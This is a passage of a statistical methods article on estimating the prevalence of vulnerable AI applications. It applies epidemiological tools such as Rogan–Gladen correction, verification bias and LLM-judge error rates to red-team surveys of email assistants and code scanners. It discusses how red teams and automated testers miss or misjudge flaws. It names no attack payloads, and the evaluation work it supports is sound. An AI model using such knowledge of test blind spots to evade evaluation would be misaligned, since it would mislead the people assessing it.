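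| Model | Runs that exploited all three services | Runs that exploited at least one | Main reasons for incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 | Gave up early or reached the step limit |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 | Service outages |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 100 | Reached the step limit or declared the job finished |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 79 | Declared the job finished or gave up early |

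A prevalence survey often needs only one successful attack per application. GPT-4o-mini was the best tester by that standard, although it ranked third at exploiting all three services.

Overloaded servers at Anthropic cut short 39 of the Claude runs. Erdem's program did not resend the failed requests and recorded them as refusals, which an early draft of the paper attributed to the model's safety behaviour. Every uninterrupted run succeeded fully. The outage grew worse during the experiment, so Claude's success rate against one service fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. If each run had tested a different application, the later ones would have looked safer. Surveyors can avoid this by testing applications in random order, and by recording interrupted tests as inconclusive and repeating them.

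The experiment used old models, and the flaws were not prompt injections. Because it had only one target, it measures how consistent each tester is rather than how sensitive each tester is across a population. But the results of a survey that tests each application once with a single tester are subject to the same kind of variation.

Results also vary between red teams, which are groups of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A review of research in the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Finding no problems doesn't establish that the risk is low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when a team has limited access or resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety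 Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities, although experts can consistently get harmful behaviour out of leading AI systems.

Teams also differ in what they attack. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), crowdsourced teams worked under time limits, while expert teams had fewer restrictions and sometimes received models without their safeguards. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that most teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. For the email assistants, testing the model alone could cause both kinds of error, by missing a leak through a badly designed tool and by flagging a product whose safeguards block the attack.

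### From responses to applications

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on single responses, but a survey classifies whole applications. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If surveyors collect 100 independent responses from an application that isn't vulnerable, and count it as vulnerable if the judge flags any of them, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The test's specificity is therefore 37% per application, even though the judge's is 99% per response.

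Requiring more alarms raises the specificity but lowers the sensitivity. The table gives the chance of flagging each of three applications after 100 attempts, with a judge that also detects 90% of real successes. Only the application in the last column is vulnerable under the case definition, which requires a success rate of at least 6.7% per attempt.

| Alarms needed to flag an application | No attack ever succeeds | 2% of attacks succeed | 10% of attacks succeed |
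|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8% | 53% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 15% | 97% |
| 7 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 88% |

A rule that flags an application after three alarms would flag more than half of those that fail 2% of the time. The surveyors would miss this if they checked the rule only against applications that never fail.

Vets have the same problem when they test several animals to classify a herd. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* explains that a herd test's specificity falls as more animals are tested. *Prevalence of Mycobacterium avium in Slaughter Pigs* considers 36 blood samples per farm. If half of a farm's pigs are infected and the test detects 10% of infected pigs, there is an 84% chance of at least one positive sample but only a 54% chance of at least two. If the test's specificity is 99.5% per pig, classifying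 farms as infected after one positive sample would wrongly flag about 17% of healthy farms. Requiring at least two would reduce that to about 1.4%.

The best cut-off also depends on how the case definition treats intermediate cases. In *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies*, a paper on a cattle virus, some herds had an intermediate share of animals with antibodies. The best cut-off was six positive animals out of ten if those herds counted as negative, and arguably two if they counted as positive.

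These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent. A judge might make all its errors on one product because it misclassifies the product's unusual refusals. If a judge is always wrong about 1% of sound applications and always right about the rest, its false-alarm rate per response is still 1%, but it flags 1% of sound applications instead of 63%. Requiring more alarms before flagging an application would not help, because the misjudged applications set off an alarm every time. Surveyors therefore need to know how errors cluster before they can convert an error rate per response into an error rate per application.

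A simple remedy is to have a person read every flagged response before it counts. With 1,000 sound applications and 100 responses from each, the judge would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so the person would read about 1,000 responses instead of 100,000. This review can remove most of the false positives but cannot recover successes that the judge missed.

### What repeating a test can achieve

A surveyor who worries about missed cases may run the test again. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how much this helps when language models search source code for flaws. The researchers chose 50 known flaws that models found on some runs and missed on others, then had 50 models look for each flaw ten times, for a total of 25,000 trials.

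If each of the ten runs had the same independent chance of success, the number of successes would follow a binomial distribution. The actual results were overdispersed, meaning that they varied more than this distribution predicts. A model succeeded in all or nearly all runs on some flaws, and in few or none on others, more often than its average ability and the flaws' average difficulty would suggest.

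The researchers described this with a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of success itself varies around an average *p*. A parameter κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's kappa) measures how closely the chances cluster around that average, and a smaller κ means more variation. They estimated κ at about 6.8. In the usual form of the model, the correlation between two runs is 1/(κ + 1), here about 0.13. The chance of missing a flaw in all *n* runs is the product of these terms, for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1:

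(κ(1 − p) + i) / (κ + i)

For flaws that a model finds 30% of the time on average, the difference grows with the number of runs:

| Runs | Share found if runs were independent | Share found with κ = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 69% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96% |

A surveyor who measured a sensitivity of 30% for one run and assumed the runs were independent would expect to miss 3% of cases after ten runs, but would actually miss 11%. It is safer to measure sensitivity directly at the number of runs the survey will use.

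Testing with several models can work better than repeating the test with one. The best model in the ICML study found an average of 26.7 of the 50 flaws in one run. Repeated scans with that model cost $41 to reach at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more flaws, while a mixture of cheap models reached the same target for under $1. These figures probably overstate the benefit for ordinary flaws, because the researchers selected flaws with unstable results.

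Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, found a similar but smaller advantage without selecting for instability. They gave ten inexpensive models 95 flaws that their company, the security vendor AISLE, had discovered in open-source software. On average, one run found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. Four runs of the strongest model found 65 flaws, while one run of each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. Eleven flaws were missed by all ten models, even after four runs each with extra background on the code, so no combination of these models would have been likely to find every flaw.

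### Establishing the true status

To measure sensitivity and specificity, surveyors need applications whose true status they know. For the email assistants, a good reference standard would be to make 1,000 attempts using messages from the full collection and have people check every message the assistant sends. An assistant with a true success rate of 10% would nearly always score between 8% and 12%, clearly above the threshold of 6.7%. The status of assistants very close to the threshold would remain uncertain. Because this standard is expensive, most evaluators use a cheaper one.

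The surveyors can build applications with planted flaws, so that they know the answer in advance. They can measure specificity by building a twin of each application without the flaw. But planted flaws may be more obvious than real developers' mistakes, which would inflate the measured sensitivity. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that flaw detectors have repeatedly done much worse in realistic evaluations than on their original benchmarks. It cites work by Risse and Böhme in which leading detectors could not tell vulnerable functions from repaired versions of them. Twins are therefore a much harder test of specificity than unrelated applications without flaws.

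The number of flaws in each test case also affects how accurate a test appears. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the language model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws in C programs with one flaw per file, but 44% when there were five. A smaller model fell from 70% with one flaw to 15% with nine. Finding 15% of nine flaws still averages more than one per file, so the model might correctly flag most files as vulnerable while missing most of the flaws. Planting many flaws in one application could therefore make a test look worse at finding individual flaws but better at identifying vulnerable applications.

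Artificial cases can also be too hard. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 13 models on functions taken out of their surrounding code, and most were right only 50% to 55% of the time, close to guessing. They did better when given the missing context. Similarly, tests on an email assistant rebuilt in a laboratory without its calendar or address book could miss weaknesses that the real product has.

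Experts can also reassess real applications. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 code samples written by language models and judged 61% to be secure. The scanning tool Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but only 65% of its reports matched the experts' assessment. Comparing only the totals would have hidden this disagreement, because the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

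Experts make mistakes too, and the effect on measured sensitivity depends on whether they miss the same applications as the test. Suppose 100 applications are vulnerable, and a scanner catches 60 of them and an expert catches 80. If their errors are independent, the expert finds 48 of the scanner's 60 and 32 of the other 40. The scanner's measured sensitivity is then 48 out of 80, or 60%, which is correct. If the scanner also missed all 20 of the applications the expert missed, its measured sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75%. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, a study of medical screening trials, lists the chance that two tests miss the same case as one of the factors that determine the size of the bias.

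Experts who have seen the scanner's result may agree with it too readily, so they should work without seeing it. They should also use different methods from each other, because two people running the same attacks will tend to miss the same things.

Some studies build the reference list from all the flaws that the tested tools found. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) pooled and reviewed the findings of 24 combinations of model and software, each run twice, and identified 265 distinct security flaws. The pool omits any flaw that all of them missed. The study by Simecek and colleagues gives an idea of how much this can inflate scores, because their list of flaws did not depend on the ten models they tested. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, or 68%. If they had instead pooled what the models found in the runs with extra background, the list would have had 84 flaws,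 and the same model would have scored 77%.

Developers can use details that outsiders cannot see to confirm flaws in their own products. But surveyors usually contact only the developers of flagged applications, so the answers can be used to estimate positive predictive value but not sensitivity. When a developer doesn't reply, it is also unclear whether the alarm was correct. Of the 31 vendors whose applications Liu and colleagues found vulnerable in 2023, ten confirmed the flaw. The share of correct alarms could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 100%, depending on how many of the other 21 applications had the flaw. A developer may also reject a report because company policy excludes that kind of problem, even if the application meets the survey's definition of vulnerable.

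Surveyors can also keep copies of applications on which an attack is known to work and check whether the test finds the flaws. This method cannot measure specificity, since every case is vulnerable. Simecek and colleagues used it for source code. They don't count findings outside their list of known flaws as false positives, because these may be real flaws that nobody has verified. AISLE's own tools found the listed flaws, so the collection may favour similar tools, and the models may have seen the published flaws in training. Simecek and colleagues also told each model which files to examine, so a tool that had to search a whole project would probably do worse.

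Discarding findings that don't recur is a poor substitute for verification. Tal, Kloos and colleagues, in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran language models repeatedly on the same JavaScript code and compared the findings with those of their company's scanner. Of the 161 findings that the scanner did not report, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs and 22 in all five. Discarding the 80 could remove real flaws that are hard to find, and the 22 could still include mistakes that a model repeated in every run.

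### Checking only the flagged applications

Checking only the flagged applications should find most of the flaws efficiently, but it cannot show how many vulnerable applications the test missed. In the earlier example with 1,000 applications, checking the 220 flagged ones would establish that at least 14% of all applications were vulnerable, but it would not reveal the 60 vulnerable ones that the test missed.

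The problem is just as serious when surveyors check a few of the cleared applications. Epidemiologists call it verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which doctors screen 500 patients for cancer with a scan and then use biopsies to determine who is ill:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
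|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers and was normal in 35 of 60 people without cancer, for a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. If cancer was equally common in biopsied and unbiopsied patients with the same scan result, there were about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans (100 × 50/75) and 50 among the 400 normal ones (400 × 5/40). The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%, and the same method gives a corrected specificity of 91%, so the uncorrected figures overstated both the share of cancers the scan detects and its rate of false alarms.

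This correction works only if nothing besides the test result influenced which applications were checked. If surveyors pick cleared applications because they look suspicious, the correction will overstate the number of missed cases, so surveyors should pick from the cleared applications at random.

The result also depends heavily on a few missed cases. If doctors had found two cancers instead of five in the 40 biopsies after normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one and 100% with none. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 40 is 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 38% to 81%. With 25 cancers in 200 such biopsies, the sensitivity range would have narrowed to about 48% to 66%. A survey meant to estimate its test's sensitivity must therefore devote much of its checking to applications that passed.

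A related bias arises when flagged applications get a thorough check and cleared ones get a quick check. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blood clots in the lung in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray examination, while the other 74 had a different form of follow-up. The article concludes that using a better reference test for positive results inflates both sensitivity and specificity, but *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* states that the bias can go either way. The direction depends on the weaker check's errors. A short questionnaire that misses flaws in cleared applications will make the test look more accurate than it is, while one that reports flaws that aren't there will make it look less accurate.

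### Judges that err more on some systems

Even a judge with a known average accuracy can make one system look worse than another that is equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The attack success rates it reports are nevertheless 46% and 60%. For 100 responses from each system, these figures imply the following counts:

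| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Failed attacks that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Total flagged | 46 | 60 |
| Judge's errors | 12 missed + 8 false alarms = 20 | 5 missed + 15 false alarms = 20 |

The judge makes 20 errors on each system, but it mostly misses successful attacks on system A and mostly raises false alarms on system B. Accuracy alone hides this difference, so surveyors need to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system.

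A judge's error rates can differ between the models being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. Another study found lower attack success rates when models wrote longer responses, possibly because the judge's error rates change with length. Judges based on language models can also favour text from their own model. A survey could therefore make applications built on one company's model appear more vulnerable because of how that model writes.

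The difference persists when the judge's verdicts are used to classify whole applications. If one alarm in ten independent attempts is enough to flag an application, a judge with system A's false-alarm rate (8 in 50, or 16%) would flag 83% of sound applications, and a judge with system B's rate of 30% would flag 97%. Neither result would be usable without a higher cut-off or a person to review the alarms.

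### Moving a test to new applications

A test's sensitivity and specificity can change when it moves to a new population, even if the attacks, tester and judge stay the same. Suppose the surveyors try out their ten-attempt test on assistants that are either very weak or very strong, then use it on a population full of borderline products. With a perfect judge and a rule of one success, the results would be:

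| | Clear cases | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, vulnerable assistants | 30% | 8% |
| Success rate per attempt, other assistants | 0.1% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 57% |
| Specificity | 99% | 60% |

A test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the population being tested, which epidemiologists call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulated a disease that people have when a measurable trait passes a threshold. As the disease became rarer, the test's sensitivity fell and its specificity rose, each by up to 30%. This is probably because in a healthier population the remaining cases are closer to the threshold and most other people are further below it. A scanner developed on chatbots known to be weak may therefore miss a larger share of the vulnerabilities in ordinary products, even if it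 raises fewer false alarms.

A test's detection rate depends on the type of application as well as the severity of its flaws. In the study by Simecek and colleagues, the median model, when given extra background on the code, found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in C. An average over all 95 flaws would therefore be wrong for a survey of JavaScript programs or a survey of C programs. For email assistants, the rate might similarly vary with the underlying model or with whether the product can open attachments.

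Sensitivity also changes over time. Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train models to resist known attacks and attackers find new ones. A scanner that detected most vulnerable assistants last year may detect few of them now, because developers have blocked the specific messages it sends without fixing the underlying weakness.

The safest approach is to check the test against a full assessment of a random subsample of the applications in the survey. This avoids the spectrum effect but takes a lot of work. If 20% of assistants are vulnerable, a random subsample of 200 would include about 40 vulnerable ones. If the test caught 28 of those 40, its estimated sensitivity would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%.

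## Correcting the count for test error

Suppose a scanner flags 120 of 400 randomly sampled applications, or 30%. Surveyors who know the scanner's sensitivity and specificity can calculate the true prevalence that would produce that count. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this calculation in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence.

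### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Let p be the apparent prevalence, π the true prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The earlier formula for apparent prevalence then becomes:

p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain π gives:

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)π

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. The denominator, called Youden's index or J, is the difference between how often the test flags a vulnerable application and how often it flags a sound one. For the 120 flags in 400 applications, three different tests would give these results:

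| Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | Estimated true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.55 | 45% |
| 60% | 80% | (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.40 | 25% |
| 90% | 70% | (0.30 − 0.30) / 0.60 | 0% |

Counting applications confirms the 45%. About 182 of the 400 would be vulnerable, and the test would flag 109 of those and 11 of the 218 sound ones, for a total of 120. High sensitivity doesn't help a test with a specificity of 70%, because it would flag 120 applications even if all 400 were sound.

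The formula must use the test's sensitivity and specificity for whole applications, not a judge's rates for single responses. It cannot correct for a biased sample. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, recommends first weighting the sample to match the population and then correcting the weighted share. If the test's accuracy differs between groups of applications, each group needs its own correction.

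### How uncertain the estimate is

All three numbers in the formula are estimates. Suppose the surveyors measured sensitivity on 50 applications known to be vulnerable, of which the test flagged 30, and specificity on 100 known to be sound, of which it cleared 95. An error in any of these shares affects the estimate of 45%:

| Increase of one percentage point in | Effect on the estimate | In this survey |
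|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 1/J | Up 1.8 points |
| Sensitivity | −π/J | Down 0.8 points |
| Specificity | (1 − π)/J | Up 1.0 point |

The variance of a share x measured on m applications is x(1 − x)/m. Because the three samples are independent, their variances add up, after multiplying each by the square of its effect:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + π²Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − π)²Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

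Here n = 400 is the number of surveyed applications, n₁ = 50 the number of vulnerable ones and n₀ = 100 the number of sound ones. The terms in the square brackets are 0.00053, 0.00099 and 0.00014. Dividing their sum by 0.55² gives 0.0055, and the square root of that is the standard error, 7.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 31% to 60%.

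Surveyors who treat sensitivity and specificity as exactly known include only the variance from the flagged share and get an interval of 37% to 54%. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) criticise this common shortcut because researchers always estimate a test's accuracy from data. In this survey, 60% of the variance comes from the 50 vulnerable applications. Even scanning a million applications would only narrow the interval to between 33% and 57%.

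The formula assumes that the 400 applications are independent. If they share 17 plugins and have the design effect of 7.8 from the earlier example, the term for the flagged share becomes 7.8 times as large, and the interval widens to 20% to 71%.

A small validation sample can cause most of the uncertainty in a corrected estimate, even when the test is accurate. Edwards and colleagues describe a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. In a validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly gave negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to about 10%. Four fifths of the variance comes from the sample of 32 uninfected people. If the one false positive among them had been negative, the estimate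 would have more than doubled, to 5.7%.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The uncertainty extends further above the 45% estimate than below it, which the symmetric interval of 31% to 60% doesn't reflect. The test flagged 30 of 50 vulnerable applications, a result compatible with a sensitivity of about 46% to 72%. At a sensitivity of 46%, the estimated prevalence would be 61%, or 16 points higher than 45%, while at 72% it would be 37%, only 8 points lower.

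A bootstrap can reproduce this asymmetry. It draws 400 results at random, with replacement, from the 400 survey results, and resamples the sets of 50 and 100 validation results in the same way, each at its own size. It then recalculates the prevalence from the new samples. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval.

The bootstrap fails if the validation study found no errors. If the test cleared all 100 sound applications, every resample will also show a specificity of 100%, and the interval will include no uncertainty about false alarms. The variance formula has the same defect, because Sp(1 − Sp) is zero. But a test with a false-alarm rate of 3% would clear all 100 about one time in twenty. By the "rule of three", if something never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit for its probability is about 3/n. *Exact Inference for Disease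 Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) warns that simple bootstrap intervals can be too narrow when sensitivity or specificity is close to 100%.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value of the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity before the survey. It then updates all three using the survey and validation results. If the prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the analysis still allows for some false alarms after a perfect validation result, and its estimate of the prevalence can never be negative.

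*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on about a million simulated surveys. The Rogan–Gladen and Bayesian estimates were about equally accurate. However, the traditional confidence intervals, including Rogan and Gladen's own, contained the true prevalence much less often than they should have. Bayesian intervals contained it as often as intended, and so did those from a newer method by Lang and Reiczigel that adjusts for uncertainty in the test's accuracy.

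### Impossible estimates and weak tests

The formula can give a negative prevalence. If the test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity had flagged 110 applications instead of 120, the estimate would be −4%. Chance could easily explain this, because a test that flags 30% of sound applications will often flag as few as 110 of 400. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual practice of reporting negative estimates as zero for a survey of North Carolina residents without symptoms.

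Surveyors should keep the negative value if they plan to average several surveys. In populations with no vulnerable applications, about half of the estimates will be slightly negative and half slightly positive. Replacing the negative ones with zero makes the average positive.

A strongly negative estimate suggests something is wrong with the validation. If the same test had flagged only 60 of the 400 applications, the estimate would be −25%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test must be raising false alarms less often on the surveyed applications than on the 100 the surveyors used to measure its specificity. Edwards and colleagues note that impossible estimates can reveal validation data that do not apply to the survey.

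Weak tests are harder to spot because their estimates can look reasonable. A test with a sensitivity of 35% and a specificity of 75% has a J of 0.10. With 120 flags the estimate is 50%, but it would be 30% with 112 flags and 70% with 128. Even if the surveyors knew the test's accuracy exactly, the 95% interval would run from 5% to 95%. When J is zero, the test flags vulnerable and sound applications equally often, so the count contains no information about prevalence.

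Correcting the count can therefore make the estimate less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites work by Matthias Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one. The raw estimate is biased, but it varies less from sample to sample. With a J of 0.10, neither estimate is much use to a surveyor.

### Rare conditions and the Santa Clara survey

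When a condition is rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can account for most of the positive results. This caused a dispute in April 2020 over *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020), which estimated how many of the county's residents had been infected with the coronavirus. Of 3,330 people recruited through Facebook advertisements, 50 (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. Weighting the sample by sex, ethnicity and postcode raised this to 2.8%. Correcting for test error gave a prevalence between 2.5% and 4.2%, depending on the accuracy data used. This implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had confirmed, and a much lower death rate than other researchers had estimated.

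The estimate of specificity came from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, of which two tested positive. That is a specificity of 99.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.3% to 99.9%. Across that interval, the corrected prevalence (before weighting, and with a sensitivity of 80%) changes completely:

| Specificity | False positives expected if nobody had antibodies | Corrected prevalence |
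|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.3% |
| 99.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 98.5% | 50 | 0% |
| 98.3% | 57 | −0.3% |

All 50 positive results could have been false, because a specificity of 98.5% would reduce the unweighted estimate to zero. Bendavid and colleagues warned that a specificity below 97.9% would reduce their estimate from 2.8% to less than 1%, but that threshold applies to the weighted estimate.

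Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the unweighted data and got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8%. They concluded that the data were not strong evidence of a substantial prevalence. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence*, simulated surveys with the same sample sizes and rates. Nominal 95% intervals from the variance formula and the bootstrap contained the true prevalence only about 90% of the time. They recommend test inversion, which tries each possible prevalence and keeps those that a statistical test does not reject. In the simulations, intervals from test inversion contained the true prevalence close to 95% of the time.

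The later journal version of the Santa Clara study, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), used more accuracy data. It combined 14 assessments of specificity and again estimated 99.5%, but with a narrower interval of 99.2% to 99.7%. At 99.2%, about 27 of the 50 positives would be false and the rest would be real infections. The corrected prevalence was 1.2% before weighting (0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after (1.3% to 4.2%).

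This is conclusive only if the test was equally specific in every laboratory. Gelman and Carpenter found that the assessments in an earlier revision were inconsistent with a constant error rate. When they let accuracy vary between studies, the interval for prevalence depended on how much variation they assumed was plausible. Weak assumptions gave an interval of 0% to 16%, because they could not rule out from three studies of sensitivity that the test had missed most infections in Santa Clara. Stronger assumptions narrowed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1%.

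Estimates from other surveys of rare infections depended just as heavily on the assumed accuracy of the test. In *Assessment of population infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Ontario, Canada*, lowering the assumed specificity from 100% to 99.6% and slightly raising the assumed sensitivity cut the estimated prevalence for one period from 0.5% to 0.08%.

A surveyor looking for a rare flaw in applications has the same problem. If a scanner flags 1.5% of them, the surveyor would need to test it on at least 200 applications without the flaw, and get no false positives, to rule out by the rule of three that every flag is false. Applications are easier to check than blood samples, though, because a specialist can examine each of the 50 flagged ones directly. That removes most of the uncertainty about specificity, but the surveyor still has to estimate how many vulnerable applications the scanner missed.

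### When the test flags nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A test program generated conversations with the agent, a language model judge scored them, and an automatic gate passed or failed each one. The gate failed none of 100 conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The agent's typical problems included imaginary items in the cart and orders that did not go through after the customer had confirmed them.

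The Rogan–Gladen estimator cannot recover these defects. When p is zero, its numerator is Sp − 1, so the estimate is zero if specificity is perfect and negative otherwise.

The judge flagged suspected bugs in its notes on 125 of 220 conversations, yet the gate passed all 220 because it responded only to technical failures and fixed checks. Its developers had not connected it to the judge's scores. The scoring sheet also lacked a category for errors in tracking an order, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and confirmations under "brand voice". Surveyors can catch this kind of failure by running the whole procedure on an application with a known flaw and checking that the final count goes up.

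One conversation can contain several defects, so the count of 23 does not give a prevalence either. The count may also be too low, because only one analyst reviewed that set. When two people independently reviewed another 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from such a gate cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human data. This is correct for a test whose sensitivity might be zero. If the surveyors have shown that the test catches some cases, a count of zero does set an upper limit. Suppose a scanner with a sensitivity of 20% flags none of 300 applications. By the rule of three, it would flag at most about 1% of the population. Since it flags one in five vulnerable applications, at most about 5% are vulnerable:

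upper limit = (3/300) / 0.20 = 5%

This calculation cautiously assumes perfect specificity, since any false alarms would lower the upper limit. Sensitivity matters much more. If the 20% came from ten detections in 50 vulnerable applications, the true sensitivity could be as low as 11%, and the upper limit would rise to about 9%. The gate that Zhang and colleagues studied caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could be zero and the upper limit is 100%.

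### Checking a random part of the sample

Instead of measuring sensitivity and specificity on other applications, surveyors can thoroughly assess a random part of the survey sample. The scanner divided the 400 applications into 120 flagged and 280 cleared ones. Suppose specialists assess 40 chosen at random from each group:

| Scanner result | Share of the sample | Assessed | Found vulnerable | Contribution to prevalence |
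|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30% | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 0.30 × 0.825 = 24.75% |
| Cleared | 70% | 40 | 8 (20%) | 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% |
| Total | 100% | 80 | 41 | 38.75% |

The estimated prevalence is 39%. Of the 80 applications assessed, 41 (51%) were vulnerable, but that figure is too high as an estimate of prevalence because the specialists assessed a larger share of the flagged applications than of the cleared ones.

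The variance again has three parts, one for each assessed group and one for the flagged share:

variance = 0.30² × 0.825 × 0.175/40 + 0.70² × 0.20 × 0.80/40 + (0.825 − 0.20)² × 0.30 × 0.70/400

This gives a standard error of 5.0 points and a 95% interval of 29% to 49%. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from the cleared applications. The survey plan sets how many applications in each group to assess.

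These results also imply that the scanner has a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 91%. Putting these two figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives exactly 39% again, so the two methods agree when the accuracy figures come from the same sample with the right weights. The subsample has the advantage of avoiding the spectrum effect.

The interval is also narrower than the 31% to 60% from the separate validation study, even though the specialists assessed only 80 applications, compared with that study's 150. But the validation study might be cheaper if developers can plant flaws in test applications, and surveyors can reuse its results as long as the scanner's accuracy stays the same.

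The scanner makes the estimate only slightly more precise here. If specialists had assessed a simple random sample of 80 applications and ignored the scanner, the margin of error would have been about 10.7 percentage points instead of 9.8. A more accurate scanner would help more, because its results would leave less doubt about whether each application is vulnerable.

This method can also mislead when counts are small. If none of the 40 cleared applications had been vulnerable, the variance formula would add no uncertainty for vulnerable applications the scanner missed. By the rule of three, up to 7.5% of the cleared applications could still be vulnerable, which would add about 5 percentage points to the prevalence.

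### Prediction-powered inference

Machine learning researchers use a closely related method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), to evaluate language models. A cheap judge labels every item, people label a random part, and the difference between the two sets of labels corrects the judge's total. The test plays the part of the judge in a prevalence survey. PPI, a tuned version called PPI++ and the Rogan–Gladen estimator can all take the same form when the accuracy data come from a random part of the sample:

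estimate = share vulnerable among checked applications + λ × (flagged share among unchecked applications − flagged share among checked ones)

The methods differ only in λ (lambda), which determines how strongly the estimate responds to the test. Suppose specialists check a simple random sample of 80 of the 400 applications. By chance, the scanner has flagged 28 of these 80 (35%) but only 92 of the other 320 (28.75%). The specialists find 31 vulnerable applications, of which 22 are flagged and nine are cleared. Since the 80 contain more flagged applications than they should, they probably also contain too many vulnerable ones:

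| Method | λ | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' results alone | 0 | 38.8% |
| PPI++ | 0.49, chosen to minimise the variance | 35.7% |
| PPI | 1 | 32.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1/J = 1.70 | 28.1% |

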